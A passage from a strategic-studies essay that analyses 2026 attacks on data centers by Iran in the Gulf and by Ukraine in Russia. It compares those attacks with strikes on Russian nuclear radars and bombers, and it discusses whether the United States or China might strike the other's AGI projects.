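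Stargate UAE was a more valuable target than any of the sites Iran hit. It is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus led by G42, an Emirati AI company, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners. This phase alone is to have one gigawatt of capacity and cost $30 billion. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the project confirmed the location, which was not public.

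Nobody outside Iran's leadership knows why Iran never carried out the attack. It may have judged the air defenses too strong, or seen little value in hitting a half-built campus that had no customers to disrupt. It may also have preferred to keep the threat, since it could not bargain over a campus it had already destroyed.

Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, made both of the later threats. The Associated Press reported the October threat on 11 October, in an article that Fortune republished as *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Longer coverage followed on 13 October, including Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026). In November, Rezaei told CNN that Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century", according to Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*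 (2026).

### What Iran was asking for

The March strikes were retaliation and a warning that the war would do more damage the longer it lasted. They came with no demand that Amazon or the UAE could have met. The Modern War Institute interprets the strikes as punishment for both American companies and the local organizations that stored data with those companies.

The April strike was closer to compellence. The IRGC had said it would act if the assassinations of Iranians continued, and it then described the Bahrain strike as its first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). The IRGC said it hit seven targets with American or Israeli links in that operation, including Amazon's site, according to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*.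 Iran again presented the July attack as retaliation, this time for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). The threats of October and November were deterrent, because Iran was telling Washington not to resume something it had stopped.

Iran also argued that the data centers were military targets. Amazon is one of the companies in a Pentagon cloud computing program worth up to $9 billion. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) adds that the American military used Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. It concludes that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data. This is true of AWS as a worldwide network, but it does not show that any of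 the military work took place in Bahrain or the UAE. An attacker may not need evidence of where the work took place if the company's military contracts give it a good enough excuse.

### Little sign of an effect on Washington

The United States kept bombing Iran after the March attacks and did not visibly change its war plans because of the data centers. A ceasefire was in place by mid-May, but by then Iran had also attacked refineries and American bases and had disrupted energy shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the attacks on Amazon as part of this wider campaign against the world economy. The loss of some cloud services can only have been a small part of the pressure on Washington.

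The order of events in July was even less favorable to Iran. When the IRGC announced its strike, American forces had already bombed Iran for ten nights in a row, which they said was to protect shipping (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). The October negotiations likewise centered on reopening Hormuz and on seven Iranian conditions for ending the war.

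Iran's threats most plausibly worked in the autumn, when it made its two conditional threats and the United States had not resumed its strikes by the end of November. Deterrence may have contributed, but the United States was also holding talks and had to worry about shipping. Iran was also threatening much of the world's oil supply, so the effect of its threat to data centers is almost impossible to assess separately.

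The inequality in the earlier worked example helps to explain why the pressure was weak. There a target continues with its project if (1 − qs)V > q(C + pD). Suppose the "project" is now the American air campaign. Destroying a cloud region does nothing to ground American bombers, so s is zero. The chance of a nuclear disaster, p, was also close to zero, and the condition shrinks to

V > qC.

Washington would continue the war as long as it expected the benefits to outweigh the damage from Iranian attacks. Even losing an entire $30 billion Stargate phase would equal only about 14% of the $220 billion that Amazon alone planned to invest in 2026. Much of the loss would also fall on G42 and the UAE, which were not deciding whether to bomb Iran.

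### How the Gulf states, insurers and investors responded

In September six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the design of the five-gigawatt project. It would probably build a network of data centers across the country instead of a single ten-square-mile campus. Officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground construction, and they might put the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The sources said the review had begun soon after Iran started firing at its neighbors.

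The plan was not final, and Reuters could not determine how much it would add to the cost or construction time. G42 said work was progressing as planned. The first phase was to continue on its original site with some added protection, and its first 200 megawatts were still due in 2026.

Iran wanted the Gulf states and the United States to fear further losses. The UAE responded to the attacks by making itself less vulnerable, without making a concession. The proponents of MAIM had hoped to prevent this reaction. If the new design works, each future strike will destroy a smaller share of the country's computing capacity. Brookings doubts that hardening can reliably protect against repeated swarms of cheap drones, so the UAE may have reduced the danger only somewhat.

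Insurers reacted more cautiously than governments. A CNN article, republished as Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), reported that insurance costs for data centers were rising sharply. Joe Macejak of the broker Marsh said that some clients were thinking twice about their projects and that some insurers were unwilling to take on certain risks. Even a company that can buy coverage will have to bear some of the risk itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that cloud companies cannot reasonably promise customers that the disruptions will not recur.

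Investors had not left by the autumn. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a June forum said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. One would expect people with money in the region to say this, and they said it before the July attacks and Amazon's admission that it had lost data. But the Modern War Institute also found that very large projects in Saudi Arabia and Oman were still receiving money. Cheap energy and government funding seem to have outweighed the danger for many investors, though some projects may have been abandoned before anyone announced them.

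### Economic pain without a shared risk of war

Rezaei described his November threat in purely economic terms. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said, and he promised that no American family's wealth would escape the effects. *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, also emphasizes the billions of dollars in investments that another American attack would put at risk. The $2 trillion figure should be read with care because it resembles the total of the investment pledges that President Trump announced on his visit to the Gulf in May 2025. Those pledges were promises of future investment, and they covered much besides data centers in the region.

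These are threats of punishment rather than Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance," because Iran would still decide whether to hit back after an American attack. Iran did not claim that an attack on a data center might draw both countries into a larger war that neither wanted. That prospect could hardly have frightened Washington, which had already carried out a large air campaign against Iran.

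Two of the threats contained an element of chance. The Stargate UAE site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had targeted during the war. A missile meant for the campus could have killed some of those troops. After an Iranian attack caused American casualties in Jordan on 17 July, the American military announced that it had struck the IRGC units responsible. A stray missile near Abu Dhabi might have produced a similar response. In its video, however, Iran publicized that it knew the site's location and did not dwell on the danger to the troops.

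The other possible source of chance was a financial panic. Nobody could predict how far markets would fall after an attack on several large AI projects, and neither government could easily stop the fall. Rezaei's threat resembles Schelling's slippery slope in this respect. But in Schelling's theory, both sides have to share the disaster. Years of sanctions had partly cut Iran off from American finance, so it would have lost much less than the United States in a crash of technology shares. The worst outcome would also have been a recession, which is far less destructive than a nuclear war.

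It is also unclear whether Americans found the threat frightening. Data centers had become unpopular with many people who lived near them, and TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* reported that some Americans responded by suggesting that Iran hit their local ones instead. These jokes are poor evidence of how voters would behave in a crash, but they hint that the public may not see data centers as its own, which could make threats against them less coercive.

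### A war already under way

The attacks on data centers did not widen the war much. Iran was already firing at the Gulf states when it first hit Amazon. The July attack on Amazon came alongside claimed missile and drone attacks on American bases in Bahrain and Kuwait, and by then the two sides had been hitting each other's infrastructure for days. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2026), the United States was bombing bridges and roads in southern Iran, and Iran struck a Kuwaiti power and desalination plant on 18 July, probably in response to an alleged American strike on an Iranian one. Countries that depend on desalination for drinking water would presumably consider such an attack far more serious than losing a cloud region.

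There is one sign of escalation in kind. According to the CNN article in Egypt Independent, the United States responded to Iran's attacks on data centers by attacking one of Iran's. This may refer to the strike on Bank Sepah. If so, the attacks on Amazon led within ten days to an attack on an Iranian bank's data center, which led Iran to threaten banks across the region, and the range of economic targets grew with each step. But the main participants stayed the same, and both sides were already using far more destructive weapons against other targets.

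The outcome might have been different if the data center strikes had killed many people. In October, the Houthis, a Yemeni movement backed by Iran, hit a passenger terminal at Riyadh airport and killed 12 people. The Associated Press called the attacks on the airport a major escalation in the war between the Houthis and Saudi Arabia. The attacks on data centers mainly destroyed equipment and data, which made them easier for the United States and the host governments to absorb.

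### How far the case can be generalized

Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the United States did not have to consider whether its response would lead to nuclear retaliation. The case suggests that the United States regards attacks on its companies' commercial data centers abroad as far below its own nuclear threshold. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the attacker had a second-strike force, because each government would also have to guess what the other might do with its nuclear weapons.

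The data centers were in countries that were not the main parties to the war. The UAE and Bahrain hosted American forces, but Responsible Statecraft says the Gulf states had not explicitly endorsed the war and had privately expressed concern about it. An attack on a data center in Virginia or Texas would hit American territory, so Washington would find it much harder to treat as another country's loss. The Modern War Institute expects a location inside a great power's borders to deter all but the most aggressive attackers.

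Iran hit mostly ordinary cloud computing. The loss was expensive for customers but did not set the United States back in a race to build more capable AI. A government that believed it had lost a decisive lead along with its chips might respond far more violently than Washington did to the strikes on Amazon's buildings in Bahrain.

Timing matters most for judging escalation risk. Iran had already been at war for a day when its first drones reached Amazon's data centers, whereas an attack on a data center in peacetime might start a war.

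## Ukrainian attacks on Russian data centers and nuclear forces

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, but Ukraine has attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces and some of its largest data centers. Ukrainian drones struck early-warning radars in May 2024, nuclear-capable bombers on 1 June 2025, and the data centers that housed three of Russia's most powerful supercomputers in October 2026. All of these targets were on Russia's own territory, whereas the American companies' data centers that Iran hit were in the Gulf. Because the same two governments were fighting the same war throughout, the attacks allow an unusually direct comparison between striking data centers and striking nuclear forces.

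### The exchange of strikes on data centers

Russia struck first, stepping up its attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications in mid-September 2026. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thought the Kremlin was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after setbacks on the battlefield (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure*, 2026). About 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had internet problems after a drone attack on 23 September, but one provider restored service to most of its customers within about two hours (Antoniuk, *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*, 2026).

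More strikes followed that week. One damaged a data center belonging to the telecom company Datagroup, which kept its services running from backup sites. Another shut down a rival's data center and interrupted several television channels. Russia's Defense Ministry said the sites handled intelligence for the Ukrainian military, and the next day it posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

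On 8 October Ukrainian drones started a fire that shut down a data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. The data center belonged to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and one of its largest cloud services. By then Russia had damaged or destroyed the data centers of at least eight Ukrainian companies. "We hit back," President Volodymyr Zelensky told journalists, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026).

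A day later, Ukraine hit Yandex's largest data center, in Kaluga, and on 11 October it hit a third, in Vladimir. On 14 October it attacked a site that Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, was building in Balakovo. Four days later it struck a data center in St. Petersburg that served the social network VKontakte. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that Yandex had practiced for losing one data center but lost three in four days.

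Nobody was hurt at Sasovo. The attack on Balakovo killed one person and damaged several apartment buildings, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). Balakovo has one of Russia's biggest nuclear power stations, so a stray drone could have caused a much more serious incident than the loss of an unfinished data center.

### What Russia lost

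The disruption spread beyond Yandex to banking, ride-hailing, navigation and online shopping, and some commercial courts reportedly postponed hearings. The sites hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data center capacity. Most services were running again by mid-November, but full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex said it had permanently lost about 3% of the cloud customer data affected by the strikes.

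It is less clear what happened to Yandex's three supercomputers. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were in Sasovo, and Galushkin was in Vladimir. Chervonenkis is the most powerful supercomputer that Russia has publicly disclosed. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports that four specialists interviewed by the science publication T-invariant were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had been seriously damaged, and thought replacing ruined chips could take years. Eleven days later Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

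Yandex had a commercial reason to reassure its customers, and the specialists seem to have been judging from outside. But the company also said it would use the machines to train language models "once brought back online", so even by its own account, all three were still out of service more than two weeks after the first attack.

These strikes are the closest precedent for an attack on a nuclear-armed state's AI development. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes them as apparently aimed at Russia's AI ambitions. But Zelensky presented the attack on Sasovo as retaliation and did not demand that Russia halt any AI project. Any harm to Russian AI was therefore denial rather than coercion, and it may have been partly unintended.

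Russia also had much less to lose than the United States or China would. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Russian university's estimate that Russia is three to five years behind both countries in AI, and it expects the strikes to have almost no effect on the global race. The Yandex supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, which went on sale in 2020. The Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point put the design capacity of the Kaluga site at 63 megawatts, about a sixteenth of a one-gigawatt frontier campus. Russia's leaders could not have believed that Ukraine had just deprived them of a decisive technological lead.

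### Moscow's response

Two days after the attack on Sasovo, Russia hit a data center in Odesa and a bank's facility in Kyiv. On 15 October, speaking about Ukrainian complaints over attacks on energy facilities and data centers, President Vladimir Putin said of the Ukrainians, "They started it. They shouldn't have started it." The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) presents this as a statement that Russia was retaliating for the attacks on its own sites. Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026) describes it as unclear whether he meant Ukraine's attacks on data centers or Russia's.

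On 19 October Russian ballistic missiles destroyed a Datagroup data center so completely that the company could not restore it, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, counted five Ukrainian data centers hit that month, based on Defense Ministry reports (*Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers*, 2026). Some of these strikes may have been retaliation, but Russia had been attacking such sites for weeks before Ukraine hit any Yandex data center, so it probably would have continued anyway.

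Putin's government treated the loss of the data centers as a problem of economic defense. His spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Yandex was dealing with the consequences and that the government was discussing the matter, according to RIA Novosti's *Песков* (2026). Peskov had sounded more threatening in August, when Ukraine attacked the warehouses of an online retailer. "Responses are felt in Kyiv every day, every night," he said, quoted in Meduza's *Kremlin on Ukrainian strikes on Ozon warehouses* (2026). Neither he nor Putin is on record as mentioning nuclear weapons in connection with the data centers.

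The statement closest to a nuclear threat came on 23 November from Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council. He wrote in a law journal that Ukraine and NATO had "already created situations in which Russia considers the possibility of launching a nuclear strike" (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*). But he also wrote that Russia had seen no direct need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, which Vedomosti put in the headline of *Медведев* (2026). The quoted passages do not single out data centers, and Medvedev often makes such threats. A week before Medvedev's statement, Putin had joined Presidents Trump and Xi in declaring that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war.

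The Institute for the Study of War thought the article was meant to frighten Western governments into making Ukraine stop its drone and missile strikes on Russia, according to *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of its assessment. If so, Medvedev's threat was meant to cover the whole campaign, of which strikes on data centers were a small part. Nearly half of Ukraine's recorded strikes deep inside Russia in November were on the oil and gas industry, and they affected about 60% of Russia's refining capacity, according to Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026).

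Russian companies looked for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*. Ukraine had already copied important data to servers in allied European countries. Moving computing abroad makes each site a less valuable target, but it also makes further attacks riskier because they could hit other countries. A Russian strike on Ukraine's servers in an allied country could bring in NATO, and a Ukrainian strike on servers in Belarus would hit a country that Russia has promised to defend with nuclear weapons if necessary.

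### The radars

On 23 May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked a station at Armavir, in southern Russia, where two early-warning radars detect ballistic missiles coming from the south. Satellite photographs showed damage to one of the radar buildings. Three days later, a drone flew more than a thousand kilometers to attack another early-warning radar near Orsk. It is uncertain whether the drone did any damage.

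Early-warning radars give leaders several minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons before incoming ones arrive. An American official told the Washington Post that the United States worried Russia might see the attacks as an attempt to weaken its nuclear deterrent against the United States. The official said the radars had not been helping Russia's war in Ukraine. A Ukrainian official replied that Russia used them to monitor Ukrainian military activity. The radars are badly suited to tracking low-flying drones, but some analysts thought the ones at Armavir might be able to detect ballistic missiles fired toward Crimea.

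Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator who used to run the space agency, blamed the United States and warned that strategic security between the nuclear powers might collapse. The government reacted less dramatically. Russia held exercises with short-range nuclear weapons that month, but it had announced them on 6 May and begun them on 21 May, before the attack on Armavir. If it had announced and begun them after the attack, they would have looked like a nuclear response to the radar strikes.

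The United States was worried about Ukraine's choice of target, but not enough to rule out all strikes inside Russia. On 30 May, the day after the Post's report, American officials confirmed that President Joe Biden had allowed Ukraine to use American weapons against some military targets inside Russia near Kharkiv.

Damage to a radar creates a risk that lasts until the owner repairs it, because any false alarm in the meantime will be harder to check. In January 1995, Russian radar operators picked up a research rocket launched from Norway and at first feared that it might be an American missile. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, but continued radar tracking helped officers dismiss it by showing that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

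### The bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked several air bases across Russia, one of them in Siberia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials thought it had hit as many as 20 and destroyed about ten. Most were nuclear-capable bombers that Russia was using to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. These aircraft are an example of entanglement, because Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to destroy them but their loss also reduced Russia's nuclear forces.

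Keith Kellogg, President Trump's envoy for Ukraine, said afterward that the level of risk was "going way up" because a country that attacks part of an opponent's nuclear forces cannot know how the opponent will react. This is close to Schelling's account of how risk arises, but Kellogg was worried about the risk and was not recommending that anyone use it.

Trump spoke to Putin by phone on 4 June and reported that Putin had said "very strongly" that he would have to respond. On the night of 5 June, Russia attacked Ukraine with more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles, killing several people in Kyiv. Russia's Defense Ministry called the attack a response to Ukrainian terrorism. Four days later, it described a strike on a Ukrainian airfield as part of the reply to the raid on Russia's bombers. These attacks were large, but Russia had been making similar ones for years. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy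 foreign minister, played down the losses and said that Russia would repair the damaged planes.

Russian and Ukrainian negotiators still met in Istanbul the day after the raid and agreed to exchange prisoners. Russia moved some of its bombers to bases farther from Ukraine and kept using bombers in the war.

Most of Russia's long-range nuclear warheads are on submarines and land-based missiles, so losing about ten bombers did not threaten its second-strike force. Russia had also absorbed earlier Ukrainian attacks, including one that killed three servicemen at the Engels bomber base in December 2022. Each attack that Moscow answered with conventional weapons made it easier for Ukraine to risk the next.

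### The 2024 nuclear doctrine

Putin signed a new version of Russia's nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024, six months after the radar strikes and about six months before the attack on the bombers. It lists circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons, but does not require their use in any of them. Four provisions bear on the Ukrainian attacks:

- **Attacks on facilities that nuclear forces need in order to respond.** Russia may use nuclear weapons if an enemy acts against important state or military sites and so threatens its ability to retaliate. This provision was already in the 2020 doctrine, so it applied when Ukraine hit the radars.
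- **Massed air attack.** Russia may act on reliable information that a large number of aircraft, missiles or drones has been launched and is crossing its border.
- **Conventional aggression.** The 2020 text spoke of a threat to the state's very existence. The new one requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.
- **Joint attack.** Russia treats aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state takes part in it or supports it.

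The radars fit the first provision best because their warning helps Russia launch its missiles before an attack destroys them, although losing one radar on the southern side would not have prevented retaliation. The bombers fit it less well because the rest of the nuclear force remained intact. A commercial data center would fit it only if it also served the nuclear command system.

The provision on massed air attack complicates this ranking because it could apply whatever the target is. Ukraine sends large numbers of drones into Russia on many nights, and on a strict reading this could regularly meet the condition, including when the drones are heading for data centers or refineries. Medvedev's claim that Ukraine had already created the necessary situations is therefore at least arguable under the doctrine's text. But if Russia's enemies can meet the written conditions hundreds of times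 without a nuclear response, the doctrine is a poor guide to the actual nuclear threshold. Its vagueness lets Moscow make threats without committing itself to carry them out.

The changes also had more to do with Western missiles than with the radar strikes. Putin announced them in September 2024, while Ukraine was asking for permission to fire American and British missiles deep into Russia, and signed them two days after news broke that Biden had agreed. Two days later, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The radar strikes may have influenced the new text, but there is little evidence that they did.

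### Compute against nuclear forces

| Question | Data centers, October 2026 | Radars, May 2024 | Bombers, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the attack start events outside both governments' control? | No sign of it | No sign of it, but a gap in warning could have made a later false alarm worse | No sign of it |
| How fast did events move? | Russian strikes within two days, then several weeks of attacks by both sides | No distinct military response | An announced retaliation within a week |
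| How near did they come to nuclear forces? | The data centers had no known nuclear role | They damaged part of the warning system | They destroyed nuclear-capable aircraft |
| Did Russia change its conduct? | It kept hitting Ukrainian data centers | No visible change | It moved bombers but continued its attacks |

Ukraine's attacks on data centers caused less nuclear alarm than its attacks on Russian nuclear forces. American officials spoke of nuclear danger after the attacks on the radars and bombers, but nobody of similar rank seems to have done so after the attacks on Yandex and Sberbank. Trump's complaints in October 2026 about Ukrainian strikes were about refineries and the price of oil.

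The kind of target is probably the main reason, but other things had also changed. By 2026 Western governments had repeatedly watched Russia tolerate attacks that were supposed to be intolerable, and they may have become harder to alarm. Russia had also attacked data centers first, which made it awkward for Moscow to call Ukraine's reply an outrage. The United States, meanwhile, was occupied with its war against Iran.

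The alarm also depended on more than the amount of damage. One damaged radar worried Washington, although Russia lost far more in the attack on the bombers. Ukraine had an obvious reason to hit the bombers, which were firing missiles at its cities, but its reason for hitting the radars was much harder to see from Moscow. Russia could therefore suspect that somebody was preparing the way for a nuclear attack. An attack on a data center that trained a country's most advanced AI might leave that country similarly unsure what the attacker planned to do next, even if the data center contained nothing military.

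The Ukrainian announcements of the 9 October attack on Kaluga also listed a research institute that works on missile launch complexes and a center for dismantling intercontinental missiles, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). Neither site was part of the force Russia would use to retaliate, but a government that feared for its nuclear weapons could have seen a pattern in the night's targets. An attacker who wants a raid on data centers to look limited therefore has to consider what else it is hitting at the time.

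None of the attacks made Russia give way. Ukraine may have hoped that hitting Yandex would stop the attacks on its own data centers, but they continued, and one destroyed the Datagroup site on 19 October. The raid on the bombers left Russia with fewer aircraft to fire missiles at Ukraine, which is denial. Russia later took more care over where it kept its bombers so that it would lose fewer of them, but it made no concession in the war out of fear of escalation.

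The escalation risk seems to have influenced mainly the United States, which supported Ukraine and would have been in danger if the war had turned nuclear. This complicates Schelling's mechanism, because an attack can frighten the attacker's supporters more than its target. A target that notices this has a reason to exaggerate the danger, as the Institute for the Study of War believes Medvedev was doing.

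### What the absence of nuclear use shows

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon after any of these attacks. Perhaps the risk was always tiny, since Putin had plenty of conventional ways to punish Ukraine, and nuclear use would have alienated China and might have brought the United States into the war. Or perhaps the risk was real and both countries were lucky. Bob Woodward's *War* (2024) reports that in autumn 2022, when a large Russian force near Kherson was in danger, the White House thought there was about a 50% chance that Putin would use a short-range nuclear weapon. Russia did not use one then either, and nobody can now check whether the estimate was right.

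A few strikes without nuclear use provide little evidence about which of these readings is right. If each of the five October strikes carried a 5% risk of nuclear use, about the level at which the target gives way in the earlier worked example, the chance that all five would pass without it is 77% (0.95^5). If each carried a 0.1% risk, the chance is 99.5%. Someone who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely should therefore still give the higher one a 44% chance. Ruling out a 5% risk with 95% confidence would take 59 independent strikes in a row without nuclear use.

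The intermediate steps are more informative because they should happen more often than the disaster. Suppose each data center strike had a 30% chance of causing a serious incident, such as a nuclear alert, as in the earlier example based on Pauly and McDermott. The chance of no serious incidents in five strikes would then be only 17%. If the alternative is a 1% chance per strike, and both estimates start out equally likely, five strikes without a serious incident would lower the probability of the 30% estimate to 15%.

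This supports the view that the strikes on data centers carried little risk, but only if any dangerous incidents would have become public. The B-59 incident stayed secret for decades. Russia could have secretly raised the readiness of some forces in October 2026, and foreign intelligence services might have noticed and kept quiet. But unlike the Cuban crisis, the data center strikes did not bring nuclear-armed units into contact with the enemy.

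The record can also lead survivors to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have left nobody to record them, a bias that Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Philosophers dispute whether it requires any correction to ordinary statistics. It matters little for the use of a single short-range nuclear weapon, which seemed the most likely possibility in Ukraine, because plenty of people would have survived to record it. It would matter more for a full exchange between Russia and the United States.

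Ukraine's attacks were not independent tests of how Russia would respond, because Putin was in power throughout. If he had privately decided never to use nuclear weapons over a few buildings or planes, even a hundred such attacks would be evidence of only that one decision. They would be weaker evidence of how a different leader would respond, or how Putin would if he faced defeat. Ukraine also chose its targets partly by judging what Russia would tolerate. It may have avoided the attacks that seemed too dangerous, which would make those it carried out a sample of the safer ones.

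Already being at war affects the risk of escalation in two opposite ways. Forces were active and tempers were high, which could have made misjudgment more likely. But Moscow knew who its enemy was and was already bombing it every night, so it could answer an attack on a data center by adding a few targets to its nightly strikes. A government attacked in peacetime would have no such routine and would have to decide whether it was at war.

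The first reading is better for the data centers. There was no known alert and no nuclear threat tied to them, Russia had lost nothing its survival depended on, and it had an easy way to retaliate. The case of the bombers is less certain, because American officials were worried and Russia had a written policy that could be stretched to cover them. The lack of escalation is least informative for the radars. The main danger was that Russia might mistake a false alarm for an attack while part of its warning system was damaged, and if no serious alarm came from the direction those radars covered, that danger was never tested.

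## A strike between the United States and China: scale and speed

Iran and Ukraine attacked data centers to hurt enemies they were already fighting. But most of the debate about coercion concerns the United States or China attacking the other's data centers to stop it from building an AI that the attacker fears. Neither country has done this. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report urging American officials to work out when they might launch such an attack.

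### The CNAS report

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is imminent or already exists. It defines AGI as AI that can match humans at a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. The published summary describes four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. The paper recommends that officials hold an exercise to rehearse when and how they might try to stop a Chinese AGI project. It also advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI, to get better at tracking progress toward AGI, and to open diplomatic channels with China about it.

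The summary does not mention bombing, which became the focus of the press coverage. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that bombing would "cross a major threshold" in US-China relations. Stokes also wrote that a state that had fallen behind could try infiltration or cyberattacks, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French site Developpez.com, reports that he called strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. CNAS recommends only studying whether and how to intervene, though Wilkins presents the report as a call to prepare for strikes.

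At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, replied that attacking Chinese data centers over how China might use them in the future would be extremely reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers. The Chinese news site Guancha put Hartung's charge of recklessness in its headline. The site acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy, but said that discussing such strikes openly would poison the atmosphere and that competition over technology is no reason for war.

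Some people in China had therefore noticed the possibility of an attack, as Schelling's mechanism requires. But nobody had told China how to avoid one. The recommendation to study intervention made no demand, and Guancha took it as a sign of American hostility.

Stokes's scenario also starts from an unlikely position. His report cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States leads China by some months in frontier models. The United States would therefore have a reason to attack only after a surprise Chinese breakthrough, perhaps in robotics, and it would have had the least warning in that case. If the American lead lasts, China has more reason to attack than the United States does.

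CNAS adds that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because its owner would have to find worthwhile uses for it. That lowers the stakes for both sides. In the earlier example, a threat worked when the escalation risk was between 5% and 7%. If the project is worth half as much to its owner, and stopping it is worth half as much to the attacker, the range becomes 2% to 3%.

### Reasons to expect a slow crisis

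Training a frontier model can take months, so a government that objects to a rival's project could complain, wait for an answer, try limited sabotage and wait again. The rival could stop the project at any point. If the sabotage is covert, both governments can pretend nothing has happened, as Syria did after Israel bombed its reactor.

The loss of a data center also does not require an immediate response, because its owner loses nothing more by taking a week to decide what to do. Meanwhile, engineers can restart some of the work elsewhere, as most of Amazon's customers in Bahrain did.

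Mazarr gives another reason to expect leaders to have time. He thinks many of the gains from advanced AI will take years to become tangible, because people have to validate scientific discoveries and manufacture new products. He considers some fields, such as biology and strategic decision making, too complex for even a very intelligent AI to transform quickly. A government that fell behind could then try to catch up instead of having to choose immediately between war and subjugation.

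If all this is right, a brief attack would be fairly safe, but the features that make the crisis manageable also remove most of its power to coerce.

### How many targets?

The number of sites an attacker would have to hit depends on what it is trying to do:

- Ruining one training run might require an attack on a single campus, or a few linked ones, if the attacker knew where the run was taking place.
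- Crippling a country's largest AI facilities would mean hitting many more. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* considers a future in which a large share of economic activity depends on "a few dozen high-powered digital megacampuses".
- Stopping a whole national effort could mean hitting the hundreds of targets that Mazarr doubts either country could reach without nuclear weapons.

These figures are compatible, because the smaller ones apply to more modest goals. A state that wants only to delay its rival's best project for a few months may need to hit very little, but a state that believes superintelligence would end its independence has to worry about every site where the work could continue.

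Ukraine's campaign gives a rough sense of scale. The sites it hit in October 2026 held about 11% of Russia's data center capacity. If five sites account for all of that, disabling 90% would take about 40 sites of similar size, and probably more, since the remaining sites are presumably smaller on average. The American and Chinese industries are also far larger than Russia's, which would probably raise the number further. But frontier training is more concentrated than ordinary cloud computing, so the count for AI alone could be lower.

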